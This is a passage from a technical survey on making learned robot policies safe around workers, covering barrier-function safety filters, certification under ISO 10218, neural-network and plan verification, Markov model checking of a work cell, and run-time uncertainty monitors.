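| Distance | Margin h | Speed limit, worker standing still | Speed limit, worker approaching at 0.8 m/s |
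|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 m/s | back away at 0.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | back away at 0.6 m/s |

When the robot is half a metre from a stationary worker, the safety layer leaves a proposed speed of 0.4 metres per second unchanged and cuts a proposed 0.9 to 0.6, no matter how often the policy proposes 0.9.

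This example assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. A real arm that moves at one metre per second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared travels another 0.2 metres before it stops, so the margin has to include braking: h = d − 0.2 − v²/(2b), where b is the braking rate. At a distance of 0.35 metres, the simple margin is still 0.15 metres, but the margin with braking is −0.05 metres, so the arm is too close to stop in time. The motors' limits also affect the last column of the table. If the worker approaches fast enough, the motors may be unable to perform any of the permitted actions.

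### The ISO distance as a barrier

Parma and colleagues built a barrier function from the SSM rules in ISO 10218 and tested it on a UR10e, a common collaborative arm. They define

h = d_min − C

where d_min is the smallest distance they predict between the person and the arm if the arm brakes now, and C is an allowance of 0.25 metres. A camera tracks 18 points on the person's body, and the software extrapolates their movement from the measured speed and acceleration. It recalculates 500 times a second. A filter that fast could correct a diffusion policy in the middle of an action chunk, although the arm in these trials followed a fixed pick-and-place path.

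Of their two controllers, the one that can both slow the arm along its path and steer it slightly aside did better overall. It completed 789 laps in a simulated trial, compared with 41 for a conventional SSM module. On average it ran at 81 per cent of the planned speed, and it reached 93 per cent of the points on the path.

Much of this gain comes from a smaller W. The new filter assumes that a person keeps the acceleration the camera has just measured, rather than always approaching at walking speed. Suppose a worker is standing still as the arm approaches at one metre per second. The arm needs 0.55 seconds to stop, given the reaction time of 0.15 seconds and the braking rate of 2.5 metres per second squared that Parma and colleagues use. A worker who lunged at 1.6 metres per second could cover 0.88 metres in that time, but C allows for only 0.25 metres. The proof would still cover every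 proposal from the policy, but only for workers who move as the filter assumes.

When Parma and colleagues tested the controller with a real arm and a live person, the barrier value sometimes fell below zero. In some of these cases the arm was already backing away, but in others it was still moving towards the person because it could not reverse quickly enough. They suggest raising C, which would presumably lose some of the speed they had gained.

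### A filter behind a vision-language-action model

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attached a barrier function to an existing VLA, π0.5, without retraining it. Their system, AEGIS, uses a vision-language model to read the instruction and a camera image and name the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth sensors turn it into a cloud of points. The software discards the farthest 20 per cent of the points as outliers and fits the smallest ellipsoid around the main cluster. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and the barrier value is the distance between the two. The software then finds the permitted action nearest to the one the VLA proposed, which takes about a third of a millisecond.

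AEGIS was tested in 1,600 simulated runs of tabletop tasks from LIBERO, with extra objects placed near the target or in the arm's path. It raised the share of runs without a collision from 17 to 69 per cent with full movement, and from 19 to 78 per cent when the gripper could move but not rotate. Task success with full movement also rose, from 58 to 68 per cent, partly because the arm no longer knocked things over and hid the object it was meant to pick up.

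Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, provided that the software has identified the right object, the point cloud is accurate and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. In 31 per cent of the full-movement runs, the robot still hit something. Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the perception software, which sometimes picked the wrong object, misplaced it, or removed part of it along with the outliers. The filter also protected only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit things. These collisions don't contradict the theorem. The barrier value measures the distance to the obstacle as the software perceived it, so it can stay positive throughout a collision.

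The obstacles were household objects, not people, and Hu and colleagues leave fast-moving obstacles to future work. The result is evidence that a filter can greatly improve a VLA, but the filtered VLA is still far less reliable than a safety function protecting a worker at the bench must be.

### From a proof to a rated safety function

Neither of these filters has a performance level, and the obstacles to getting one have little to do with the mathematics. According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex part of such a design cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it keeps working despite the faults the designers have allowed for. In the bench arm's stop circuit, dedicated safety hardware with monitored or duplicated channels provides these properties.

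Parma and colleagues' controller runs in Python on an ordinary desktop processor. It missed its two-millisecond deadline in 0.0004 per cent of cycles, or about seven times an hour, and each time the arm repeated its previous command. An arm moving at one metre per second travels two millimetres in that time, so a single miss hardly matters. An assessor would need to know how many misses could occur in a row, which can't be determined from the average rate.

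The sensing is not safety-rated either. Parma and colleagues used a commercial depth camera, with a radar sensor to double-check the person's position. They note that the IEC published a specification for camera-based protective devices in 2022 and that manufacturers have begun to sell certified systems for tracking people, so a rated version of their filter looks achievable. AEGIS would be much harder to rate, because its safety function includes a vision-language model that selects which object matters.

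In the meantime, an integrator could use an unrated barrier filter to steer the arm smoothly around the worker, with a rated laser scanner behind it to stop the arm if the filter failed. But the scanner would have to enforce the full worst-case distance, so it would stop the arm in many situations where the filter would let it keep moving, and much of the advantage of 789 laps over 41 would disappear.

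### If the layer misses the worker

Suppose a pedestrian is missing from a robot's description of its surroundings. As Zheng and colleagues explain, the reasoning that follows may be formally correct about a world that doesn't match the real one. In that case, the policy's distribution returns to the calculation:

P(unsafe movement) = P(layer misses the worker) × P(policy proposes it | miss)

If a camera-based layer overlooks the worker in one handover out of 1,000, and the policy crosses too early in three per cent of those, an arm making 50 handovers an hour will make 0.0015 unchecked crossings per hour. That is 1,500 times the limit for PL d, though not every crossing would injure somebody. A safety-rated scanner avoids this problem because its own failure rate is low enough to meet the limit even if every movement the policy generates is unsafe.

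The two factors may also be linked, like the failures of two models trained on the same demonstrations. For example, poor light can hide the worker from both the safety camera and the policy's camera at once. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensor to reduce such shared faults. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, want the layer to share no parameters or training objectives with the model it supervises, and as little training data as possible. They concede that this is hard to ensure when the layer contains a large model, since models from different companies often learn from the same data.

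The arm can also block the safety layer's view, for example by lifting a housing between the camera and the worker. A scripted arm would do this at the same point in every cycle, so the integrator would notice, but an arm running a sampled policy might do it only once a week. The layer must therefore treat any hidden area as occupied or have a second sensor with a different view. Otherwise the claim that it works for every proposed motion is false.

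### What frequent stops lead to

A good safety layer makes an unsafe proposal harmless, but each intervention still takes time. If the policy starts an early crossing in three per cent of 400 handovers a shift, the layer intervenes 12 times, and at half a minute per restart the factory loses six minutes. Several cautious checks in series increase the lost time, because each applies its own strictest criterion. Kim and colleagues call this stacked conservatism and warn that it leads to needless stops and rejected plans. A learned failure detector would also add stops.

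Somebody will then be tempted to relax the limits. The integrator could shorten the protective distance, or assume that workers never lunge. Tuning can also turn a limit into something to be traded against performance. Parma and colleagues used optimisation software to choose settings that kept the arm moving fast while minimising tracking errors and safety violations, so violations were weighed against speed and accuracy. That is reasonable in research, but in a certified function the limit has to be fixed before anyone tunes for speed. The checksums that ISO 10218 now requires would reveal a secret change to a safety setting, but not whether an authorised change was a bad decision.

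There are better ways to recover the lost time. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) observe that risk assessment and motion programming are usually done separately, and that manufacturers often hide the details of the safety functions from users. They trained a network on records of when the safety system had slowed the robot, and the robot then chose the available task likely to be slowed least. In a packaging trial, this significantly shortened the cycle without any change to the safety settings.

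Interventions can also make the policy perform worse. Hu and colleagues found that steering around an obstacle sometimes took the arm to heights rare in the training data, where the model behaved erratically and failed to resume its task. On the longest tasks with full movement, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free runs from 17 to 60 per cent, but the success rate fell from 54 to 46 per cent. The distribution of actions the model proposes may not affect the safety proof, but it largely determines whether the robot is useful. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly recommend adding run-time assurance to a controller that already deserves some trust, not using it as a substitute for that trust.

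### When cutting the power is dangerous

Everything so far assumes that the layer has a safe state to fall back on. The bench arm has one, but a humanoid robot that loses power mid-step falls over. Ding and colleagues use the term "fail-passive gap" for this difference between conventional machines, which are safe when passive, and balancing robots, which are safe only while their controllers keep working.

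To find out exactly where certification fails, researchers built a safety system around a Unitree G1, a small humanoid that carried one-inch cubes between two stations. The cell measured 3 by 1.5 metres, and a light curtain monitored its one open side. If somebody reached through, a safety controller sent the robot a stop command over a wireless safety protocol. Existing methods can assess everything up to that point.

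Ding and colleagues could not certify the remaining part of the chain, the robot's reaction. In the Siemens emergency stop they used as a reference, two contactors cut the power, with a dangerous failure rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The G1 has no contactors in that position. Instead, software on its ordinary onboard computer receives the command and passes it to the manufacturer's balancing controller, which has to bring the robot to a standstill without toppling it. If one foot is in the air, the robot must first put it down, and braking too hard can cause a fall. Nobody has established a failure rate for either the software or the balancing controller, so the whole system has no PFH, and Ding and colleagues claim no performance level for it.

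In their measurements, the robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop, and they put the worst-case total reaction time at about 1.1 seconds. If the wireless link used the full 192 milliseconds allowed before its watchdog timer triggers a stop, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about two metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. In another test, they interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill every time. By the zero-failure bound, 12 successes are compatible with a fall in up to 22 per cent of such stops.

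The robot's controller ran a fixed sequence rather than a generative model, and the gap would be the same with any other source of commands. The gap matters here because developers often want to put generative models into humanoids. The standard response to an unpredictable policy is to stop the machine, which is not yet a certified option for humanoids.

### Hazards that distance and force do not capture

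Even a perfect layer protects only against the hazards its designers accounted for when they defined the safe set. Suppose the housings come from a heated washer and one is still hot. The arm approaches slowly, keeps every force below its limit and holds out the housing, and the worker burns their fingers. The formula h = d − 0.2 has no term for temperature. Engineers call these semantic hazards because they depend on what an object is and what people will do with it.

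Some hazards involve no contact with the robot. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, imagine a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord is looped around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm stays well clear of the pitcher, but the cord pulls it off the table. They also point out that an object's history matters. A cloth that the robot used to wipe up paint may look clean when folded, but it still has paint on it even if the task is cancelled.

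Stopping the robot may not prevent harm either. Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan across a kitchen when a child walks in. A simple rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan in its gripper, close to the child. They propose translating the hazard into a distance that the conventional layer can enforce. The monitoring software recognises that the pan is hot and increases the clearance around the child from 0.3 metres to 1.0 metre, and the conventional layer maintains that clearance while the robot puts the pan down farther away.

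This lets a simple filter handle a complicated hazard, but a learned model has to recognise the hazard first. The evidence so far suggests that recognition is the weak point. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of CORE, a system that works out from camera images where a four-legged robot should not go. The remaining failures came from misreading the scene or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary. AEGIS failed in much the same way. The uncertainty has moved from the model that proposes the action to the model that interprets the scene, so the safety proof now depends on the second model.

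At the bench, an integrator can avoid most of this because the parts are known. The integrator can list the ways they could hurt a worker, then deburr the edges, fit a temperature sensor to the tray and shape the gripper so that it can hold a housing only one way round. None of these measures depends on the policy, but making the list depends on having a fixed set of parts, which a home does not have.

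### A separate layer, or safety at every stage?

Kim and colleagues argue that robots built on large models cannot be deployed safely without separate guardrails. They propose one that screens plans for unsuitable intentions, such as handing over a knife blade-first, and another that keeps motor commands within physical limits. They argue that safety training alone leaves nothing to stop a bad decision from reaching the motors, and that real training data contain few catastrophic failures to learn from. Engineers can also test or replace a separate guardrail without retraining the whole system.

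Sinha and colleagues argue that safety should shape the choice of training data, the architecture, the training, the uncertainty estimates and the hardware, with guardrails as a "final, complementary layer". They consider it a misconception that developers can build a capable robot first and make it safe afterwards. They also worry that modules can each work correctly and still fail together. At the bench, for example, the first gate might approve a handover based on an image in which the worker's hand is open, but by the time the arm arrives, the hand is holding a bearing. Their more fundamental worry is that a guardrail for a robot that can do almost anything may need to account for almost as many hazards as the robot encounters. The guardrail would then be another large model, but the case for Simplex depends on the checker being simple.

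The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles imply, since Kim and colleagues accept that guardrails complement training, and Sinha and colleagues include guardrails in their plan. Both are position papers with no experiments comparing the approaches, but evidence from other work favours each approach for a different kind of hazard. For collisions and contact forces, integrators can buy a simple safety layer with a rating. Training can't replace that layer. Preference training by Fan and colleagues made a policy safer, but left it thousands of times less reliable than a protective stop must be.

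For hot parts, tangled cords and badly timed handovers, no comparably simple layer exists, so developers have to reduce the hazards earlier, as Sinha and colleagues propose. The erratic behaviour that followed AEGIS's corrections also supports acting earlier, and Hu and colleagues themselves recommend training on the unfamiliar positions that the filter creates. Early decisions include the choice of hardware, which Sinha and colleagues note limits what software can do, because a robot can't avoid a hazard that its sensors don't detect. An arm with only an ordinary camera may be unable to tell a hot housing from a cold one, even if several safety checks screen its commands.

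## Which parts of the system can be formally verified?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers, including cases nobody has tested. A safety filter can work without anybody knowing what the policy will do, but formal verification can sometimes prove properties of the learned component itself. Researchers can verify small neural networks, simplified models of a work cell, and single plans and movements, but not yet a whole VLA.

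### What a network verifier decides

A neural-network verifier takes a network N, a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. It looks for an input x with

x ∈ X and N(x) ∈ Y

A verifier searches a set of inputs X for one that makes the network produce a forbidden output. If it finds one, engineers can run the network on that input and see the failure. Otherwise, it either proves that X contains no such input or runs out of time and gives no answer.

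Suppose a tiny network sets the arm's speed v from the distance d to the worker, both in metric units:

h₁ = max(0, d − 0.3), h₂ = max(0, d − 0.8), v = 2h₁ − 2h₂

The function max(0, ·), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is a ReLU, a common building block of neural networks. We want to prove that v never exceeds 1 metre per second when d is between 0 and 1 metre. A quick estimate combines the largest possible h₁ (0.7) with the smallest possible h₂ (0) and gives a limit of 1.4, which is too loose because these two extremes never occur at the same distance. The verifier therefore splits the problem at d = 0.8. Below that distance, h₂ is zero and v is at most 1. Above it, v is exactly 1, so the limit holds over the whole range.

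Each split doubles the number of cases, so a network with n ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Such a network could require up to about 10⁹⁰ cases, but the method could ignore most of the splits.

They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method for solving it can take exponentially long in the worst case. The proof shows that a verifier that was always fast could quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)) equals 1 if that clause is true and 0 if it is false. A network can add up these values for all the clauses, and the forbidden output is the total that means every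 clause is true. The inputs could also be fractions, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives a simple test that excludes them: for x between 0 and 1, x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only if x is 0 or 1.

### How far the tools reach

Verification is usually easier than the worst case. Some of the original questions about the aircraft networks took days to answer, and attempts to answer others never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools in this annual contest answered all 186 of the original questions, with less than two minutes allowed for each.

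Transformers, the type of network inside a VLA, are harder to verify. One benchmark uses two vision transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Each of its 200 questions is whether changing the pixels of one small photograph by up to 1/255 of their range could change the label. Five tools each settled between 10 and 62 per cent of the questions. A sixth reported a proof for all 200, but this result is difficult to assess because the benchmark's designers had removed most photographs with a known counterexample, so a wrong answer of "safe" would rarely be caught. The organisers also marked ten of its answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. The backbone of SmolVLA, a small VLA, has about 256 million parameters, over 3,000 times as many as these transformers.

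Whether a network can be verified depends on the property being checked as well as the network's size. The winning tool proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each property concerned a single picture, and some allowed only one pixel to change.

Verifiers can in principle handle sampling too, because the noise z in a = π(z, o) is just another input that can range over a set of values. The contest includes generative networks that draw road scenes from a requested distance and four random numbers. Tools must determine whether a second network that estimates the distance from the picture always gets roughly the requested value. The best tools settled 20 of 21 such questions, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. But a diffusion policy that plans sixteen commands starts from 112 random numbers instead of four, and also takes camera images as input.

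Writing down X, the set of inputs a proof must cover, may be an even greater obstacle. "The worker is at the fixture" describes the room, but nobody knows how to translate it into a permitted range for each pixel. Most image benchmarks therefore cover images very close to a single picture. In the benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect, and one gave 94. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months, mostly with an AI coding assistant, had none marked incorrect. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the robot's computer rounds numbers, so a property that holds by only a small margin in the proof could fail on that computer.

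### Verifying only the last part of the policy

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split the policy into a large controller, which they do not try to verify, and a small safety module. In their system, FEARL, the controller processes the camera image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers, each forced to lie between −1 and 1. The safety module selects the action using this list and readings from simple sensors such as a laser scanner. It has two layers of 32 units, or about 2,000 weights in the version that works with a VLA.

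The safety rules refer only to the simple sensors. For a wheeled indoor robot with eleven laser rays, one rule forbids driving forward when the three middle rays all measure less than 20 centimetres. In general form, with s for the sensor readings and z for the controller's list, each rule is

if s ∈ R, then S(s, z) is not an unsafe action, for every z in [−1, 1]ᵏ

where S is the safety module, R is the dangerous range of readings and k is the length of the list. Since the rule must hold for every z, it doesn't matter which one the controller sends. The controller may sample, misread the image or get new weights overnight, and the certificate still stands as long as the safety module is unchanged. Here the large model's randomness drops out of a proof about a trained network, whereas a safety filter achieves this with a hand-written rule.

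Formal verification may not rule out the effects of the small module's own randomness. For robots that choose from a few actions, the verified rule can apply only to the module's most probable action. A robot that sampled from the module's output could then still pick a less probable action that the rule forbids.

A tool called ε-ProVe divides the module's input space into boxes and certifies those where it finds that the rules hold. At run time, when an input falls in a certified box, the robot carries out the module's action directly. Otherwise, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Corsi and colleagues tested this in simulation.

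| Task | Certified share of input volume | Success, without and with shield | Violations, without and with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional playground | 99.4% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1%, 71.3% | 1.3%, 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, VLA controller | 91.2% | 80.1%, 68.2% | 2.7%, 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6%, 87.2% | 1.6%, 0% | 0.74% |

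Certification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes and is needed only once per safety module. The design therefore works with a real VLA, which no verifier could analyse directly.

Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small, but the VLA's success rate fell by 12 percentage points even though the shield replaced only about one in ninety of its actions. They also prove an upper limit on the loss, which grows with task length and the uncertified volume. For a 500-step task with 8.8 per cent of the volume uncertified, that limit is at least 44 times the highest possible reward, which is too high to help a designer in this case.

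### What FEARL's certificate is worth

The certificate is itself statistical. In the simulated tasks, ε-ProVe's target was 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume was unsafe. When the contest's verifiers work correctly, the properties they prove hold without exception.

The guarantee also bounds the unsafe volume of the input space, while a robot's risk depends on the situations it encounters. If the indoor robot with the VLA visited all parts of its input space equally often, the guarantee would still allow an unsafe action in nearly 0.5 per cent of its steps, or about 66 an hour at four steps a second. If the robot spent most of its time near the unsafe pockets, the rate could be much higher. The measured rate was zero, far better than the guarantee requires, but an assessor can't use the guarantee to support a performance level. Leaving the shield on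 everywhere would be at least as safe. The certificate reduces computation and gives some idea before deployment of where the shield may have to intervene.

In a trial on a physical robot, Corsi and colleagues used a controller built on a language model instead of the VLA. They certified 77.1 per cent of the input volume, at a lower confidence of 97.6 per cent. The robot never collided in 18 episodes with the shield, while the collision rate without it was 27.8 per cent. The success rate was 61.1 per cent in both cases. If there were also 18 unshielded trials, as the percentages suggest, five ended in collisions, and all five would fall on the unshielded side by chance only about once in 44 times. The shield probably helped, but 18 episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15 per cent.

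When the laser on the physical robot returned no valid reading for a ray, the software filled in the maximum range of three metres, so the robot treated a missing measurement as free space. This would worry an assessor, because a rated safety function has to treat a lost reading as a fault. The proof still holds, because it starts from the eleven numbers and does not cover how the software obtained them.

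These robots also had to avoid obstacles on the way to a target, which is easier than sharing a bench with a person. Somebody walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 40 centimetres in one quarter-second step of the indoor simulation, twice the distance at which the rules take effect. A version for the bench would need rules based on the protective distance. It would also leave out hazards that the simple sensors can't detect, such as Corsi and colleagues' example of a glass placed near the edge of a table.

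### A work cell as a Markov model

Probabilistic model checking examines the worker, the robot and the safety controller together, but leaves out the neural network. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) modelled a cell at a British company where an operator works with a robot arm and a spot welder. The operator has four possible locations: at the table, at the shared workbench, in the cell or at the welding spot. The range finder reads "far", "near" or "close". A state of the model is one combination of such values, and each action leads to another state, sometimes with a given probability. It is a Markov model because these probabilities depend only on the current state.

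Three of the probabilities show how the calculation works. There is a 10 per cent chance that the operator enters the cell while knowing that the robot and welder are active. The range finder misses the operator in 5 per cent of entries. An active hazard that nobody detects or handles in time leads to an accident in 20 per cent of cases. If the controller always handles what the range finder reports, the probability of an accident in one work cycle is

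0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001

and over 400 cycles it is 33 per cent. The full model has many more paths, some of which loop. For these, the model checker works out the accident probability p(s) of every state s from the states that can follow it:

p(s) = Σ P(s → s′) × p(s′)

with p = 1 for accident states. The result answers questions such as "Is the probability of never having an accident above 99.9 per cent?"

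When the probability of an action is unknown, the modeller can leave the choice open, which turns the model into a Markov decision process. The model checker then calculates the probability of an accident under the worst choice. For example, an engineer who doesn't know how often a robot's diffusion policy will make it cross the bench early can let the modelled robot cross at any time and check whether the safety controller still prevents an accident. This check doesn't require the policy's distribution, provided that the real controller enforces its speed limits and stops as modelled.

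Gleirscher and Calinescu also used the model to design the controller. Their software combined possible responses, such as stopping the arm or telling the operator to leave, and selected the best combination separately under three criteria. With seven critical events, the model had 21,670 states, and each selection took less than a minute. Under one criterion, every hazard the controller sensed ended safely with probability 1. Under the other two, at least one sensed hazard was certain to lead to an accident.

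The perfect score depends on the problem setup. The paper attributes it to a criterion that rewards only the controller's actions, so the controller acts before the operator. The paper describes this as realistic because controllers are fast. The software also selected the operator's open choices together with the controller's, so the result applies to an operator who makes those choices. The paper suggests treating the controller and operator as opponents in a game instead.

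The probabilities are also poorly supported, because Gleirscher and Calinescu could not collect data from an industrial application and "had to make best guesses". If all three figures in the example were twice as high, the accident probability would be eight times as high. In *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, Gleirscher and Peleska (2021) therefore attach two conditions to such a guarantee: the assumed probabilities must err on the safe side, and the real controller must match the verified one. They propose generating the controller's code from the model and then testing it rigorously, because each transfer of the design between tools could introduce an error.

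### The worker inside the model

Four locations and an entry probability describe a person only crudely. Askarpour sorts the alternatives into three overlapping groups. One group, cognitive models, simulates what a worker knows, wants and decides. Some can represent a worker who trusts the robot too much, but cognitive models are so detailed that engineers have to simplify them heavily before a model checker can handle them. SOAR, one of the best known, performs one operation at a time, so its simulated worker can't signal while walking.

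Task-analytic models break a job into steps, and engineers can add errors as departures from the correct sequence. Askarpour and others expressed such errors in logic and checked the combined model of person and robot against a physical safety requirement. This method needs no error rates because it treats every listed error as possible, but it does not check errors missing from the list.

Probabilistic models assign a likelihood to each behaviour. Askarpour explains that this could save money, because a factory might do without an expensive safeguard against a hazard if the action that creates it has a probability far below 0.001 per cent. The worker's safety then depends on that probability, which may be a guess because data are scarce.

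Habit is also hard to represent in a Markov model. A sampled policy's rare change of route is dangerous because workers who are used to the arm may no longer watch it, so they behave differently from a new colleague in the same position. To represent this difference, the modeller has to add the worker's expectations to the state, and each addition multiplies the number of states. In their guide, Gleirscher and Calinescu warn that such models need strong abstraction to stay small.

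### Checking a plan before the robot moves

A language-model planner is easier to supervise than a VLA because its output is a readable list of steps. Engineers can write rules for the list in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as G for "always", F for "eventually" and W for "weak until". The bench might have these three:

- G (worker at fixture → gripper on its own side)
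- (not release) W (worker has grasped the housing)
- F (worker has the housing)

The plan "pick up, extend, release, wait for grasp" breaks the second rule at its third step, so the software rejects it before the arm moves and requests another from the planner. W forbids a release before the grasp but does not require a grasp, so a plan that leaves the arm at rest on its own side satisfies the first two rules but breaks the third. For a plan with branches or loops, a model checker has to follow every branch.

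As with a safety filter, the planner's randomness then affects only how often the robot has to ask again.

Such a check is useful only to the extent that its rules are right. An engineer can write them by hand for a fixed job. For open-ended instructions, *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) mentions systems such as AutoTAMP, in which a language model translates the instruction into temporal logic and conventional software solves the resulting problem. If the translation is wrong, the software may prove that the plan satisfies a requirement the worker never intended.

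Some robotics papers use "verification" for a check that doesn't prove anything. In *Do What You Say* (2025), a robot model generates ten candidate action sequences, software simulates each one, and GPT-4o judges from the images whether the subtask succeeded. GPT-4o may well catch mistakes, but its judgments can also be wrong.

### A correct plan can still produce a bad movement

A proof about a plan covers the order of its steps. It treats "extend" as a single event, although the arm may take two seconds to extend and a diffusion policy may choose its path. The arm could swing across the worker's side of the bench during that step without breaking any ordering rule. The proof also assumes that "worker has grasped the housing" is true whenever the software reports it. If the gripper's sensor registers a brush of the worker's sleeve as a grasp, the arm drops the housing without breaking the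 second rule.

LEAP applies formal checks to the movement itself. A language model writes a specification in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The specification sets the conditions that make a movement acceptable for the task, including the goal, the physics of the grip and the robot's limits. Ordinary software then searches for a movement that meets these conditions, and a verifier checks the candidate before the robot moves.

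A formal verifier can represent uncertain quantities as ranges. To hold a housing of mass m between two fingers, each pressing with force N, the grip must satisfy 2μN ≥ mg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the mass is between 1.8 and 2.2 kilograms and the friction coefficient is between 0.4 and 0.5. With the middle values, 22 newtons per finger would be enough. The verifier uses the heaviest housing and the most slippery surface, which require 27 newtons, so it does not verify a grip of 25 newtons as safe.

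On a real robot, LEAP completed 13 of 15 attempts to put a ball in a bowl and the bowl on a plate, while GPT-6 Astra, controlling the arm directly, completed 5. The checker also correctly predicted whether each of 30 recorded movements by human operators would succeed, before the movement ran on the robot. This suggests that software could check a VLA's proposals in the same way, one action chunk at a time.

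The proofs do not guarantee success, however. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, LEAP carried out only movements for which Lean had checked a proof. It still failed in 26 per cent of episodes, a figure that includes those in which it found no movement it could certify. Fan and colleagues list what a LEAP certificate does not prove: that the real scene lies within the assumed ranges, that the robot follows its commands, that the conditions hold between the checked points of the path, and that contact follows the chosen physical laws. The language model also writes the goal, so the robot is required to keep away from the worker only if somebody makes sure that the specification includes that requirement.

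None of these tasks involved a person sharing the workspace, and a person would make the ranges much wider. The position of a housing in its tray varies by only a few millimetres, but a worker can walk more than a metre during one action chunk. A certificate valid for every position the worker could reach would rule out nearly every useful movement at the bench. The software could check shorter movements against fresh measurements, but it would still have to allow for the arm's reaction and stopping time.

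## Can a robot detect that its model is about to fail?

A run-time monitor estimates whether the model is reliable at that moment, so that the arm can stop, slow down or ask the worker for help. Safety filters and plan checkers compare the robot's movement with rules written in advance, whereas a monitor could catch mistakes that no rule covers, such as fetching the wrong housing. Some monitors measure the model's own uncertainty, and others use a second model to watch the scene.

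### Comparing ten samples

A monitor can sample ten action chunks from the policy for the same camera image and measure how much they differ. If they are nearly identical, the policy assigns most of its probability to one movement. The more they differ, the more widely that probability is spread across possible movements.

Take the situation in which three per cent of the bench policy's random starts send the gripper across too early. Suppose the software draws ten chunks, sorts them into those that cross and those that don't, and carries out one from the larger group. The arm then crosses only if at least six of the ten draws do, which has a probability of about

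210 × 0.03⁶ × 0.97⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁷

or one in seven million. Extra sampling almost eliminates an error that sampling caused.

Disagreement between samples can reveal a bad sample, but not a model that is consistently wrong. Suppose the policy always crosses too early when the worker wears a reflective glove, which happens in three per cent of handovers. The overall error rate is the same as before, but in those handovers all ten samples cross too early, so the vote selects the wrong action.

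| Ten draws | Disagreement | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Nine stay on the arm's side, one crosses | Moderate | Discard the odd one |
| Five pass the parts bin on the left, five on the right, all safely | High | Carry on with either route |
| All ten cross towards a worker in a reflective glove | Almost none | Stop |

An engineer who stores one set of starting noise to make tests repeatable must still draw fresh samples for the monitor, because identical starting noise produces identical chunks.

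*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) tested several such measures on VLAs in simulation, with ten samples drawn at each step. It scored each monitor by the chance that a randomly chosen failed run looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. A coin toss would score 50 per cent and a perfect monitor 100. On tasks not used to train or tune the monitors, the measure based on the variance of the ten samples scored 71 per cent on average. Another measure, STAC, checks whether each new chunk agrees with the previous one where the two overlap in time. It scored 85 per cent with one VLA and 48 with another. Drawing ten samples also took 1.5 to 2.2 times as long as drawing one, which is a serious drawback for a robot that has to react to people.

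Instead of taking a vote, a robot can use a second model to choose among the draws. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy point out in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that vision-language models used this way can be overconfident, which makes the robot perform worse.

### Setting a threshold from 99 cases

Every monitor needs a threshold for how much uncertainty is too much. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from past cases with known answers. For the bench planner, it works as follows.

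1. An engineer collects 99 instructions from real work and notes the correct next step for each.
2. The planner gives every possible step a probability. The score of a case is 1 minus the probability of the correct step, so a high score means that the planner did badly.
3. The engineer sorts the scores. With n cases and an error target ε, the threshold is the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 cases and a target of 5 per cent, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.
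4. If that score is 0.80, the robot shortlists every step to which the planner gives a probability of at least 0.20.

Suppose the planner gives "hand over" 67 per cent, "wait" 24 per cent and "return" 9 per cent. The first two steps make the shortlist, so the robot asks the worker. If the figures were 90, 8 and 2 per cent, only "hand over" would make the shortlist, and the robot would go ahead.

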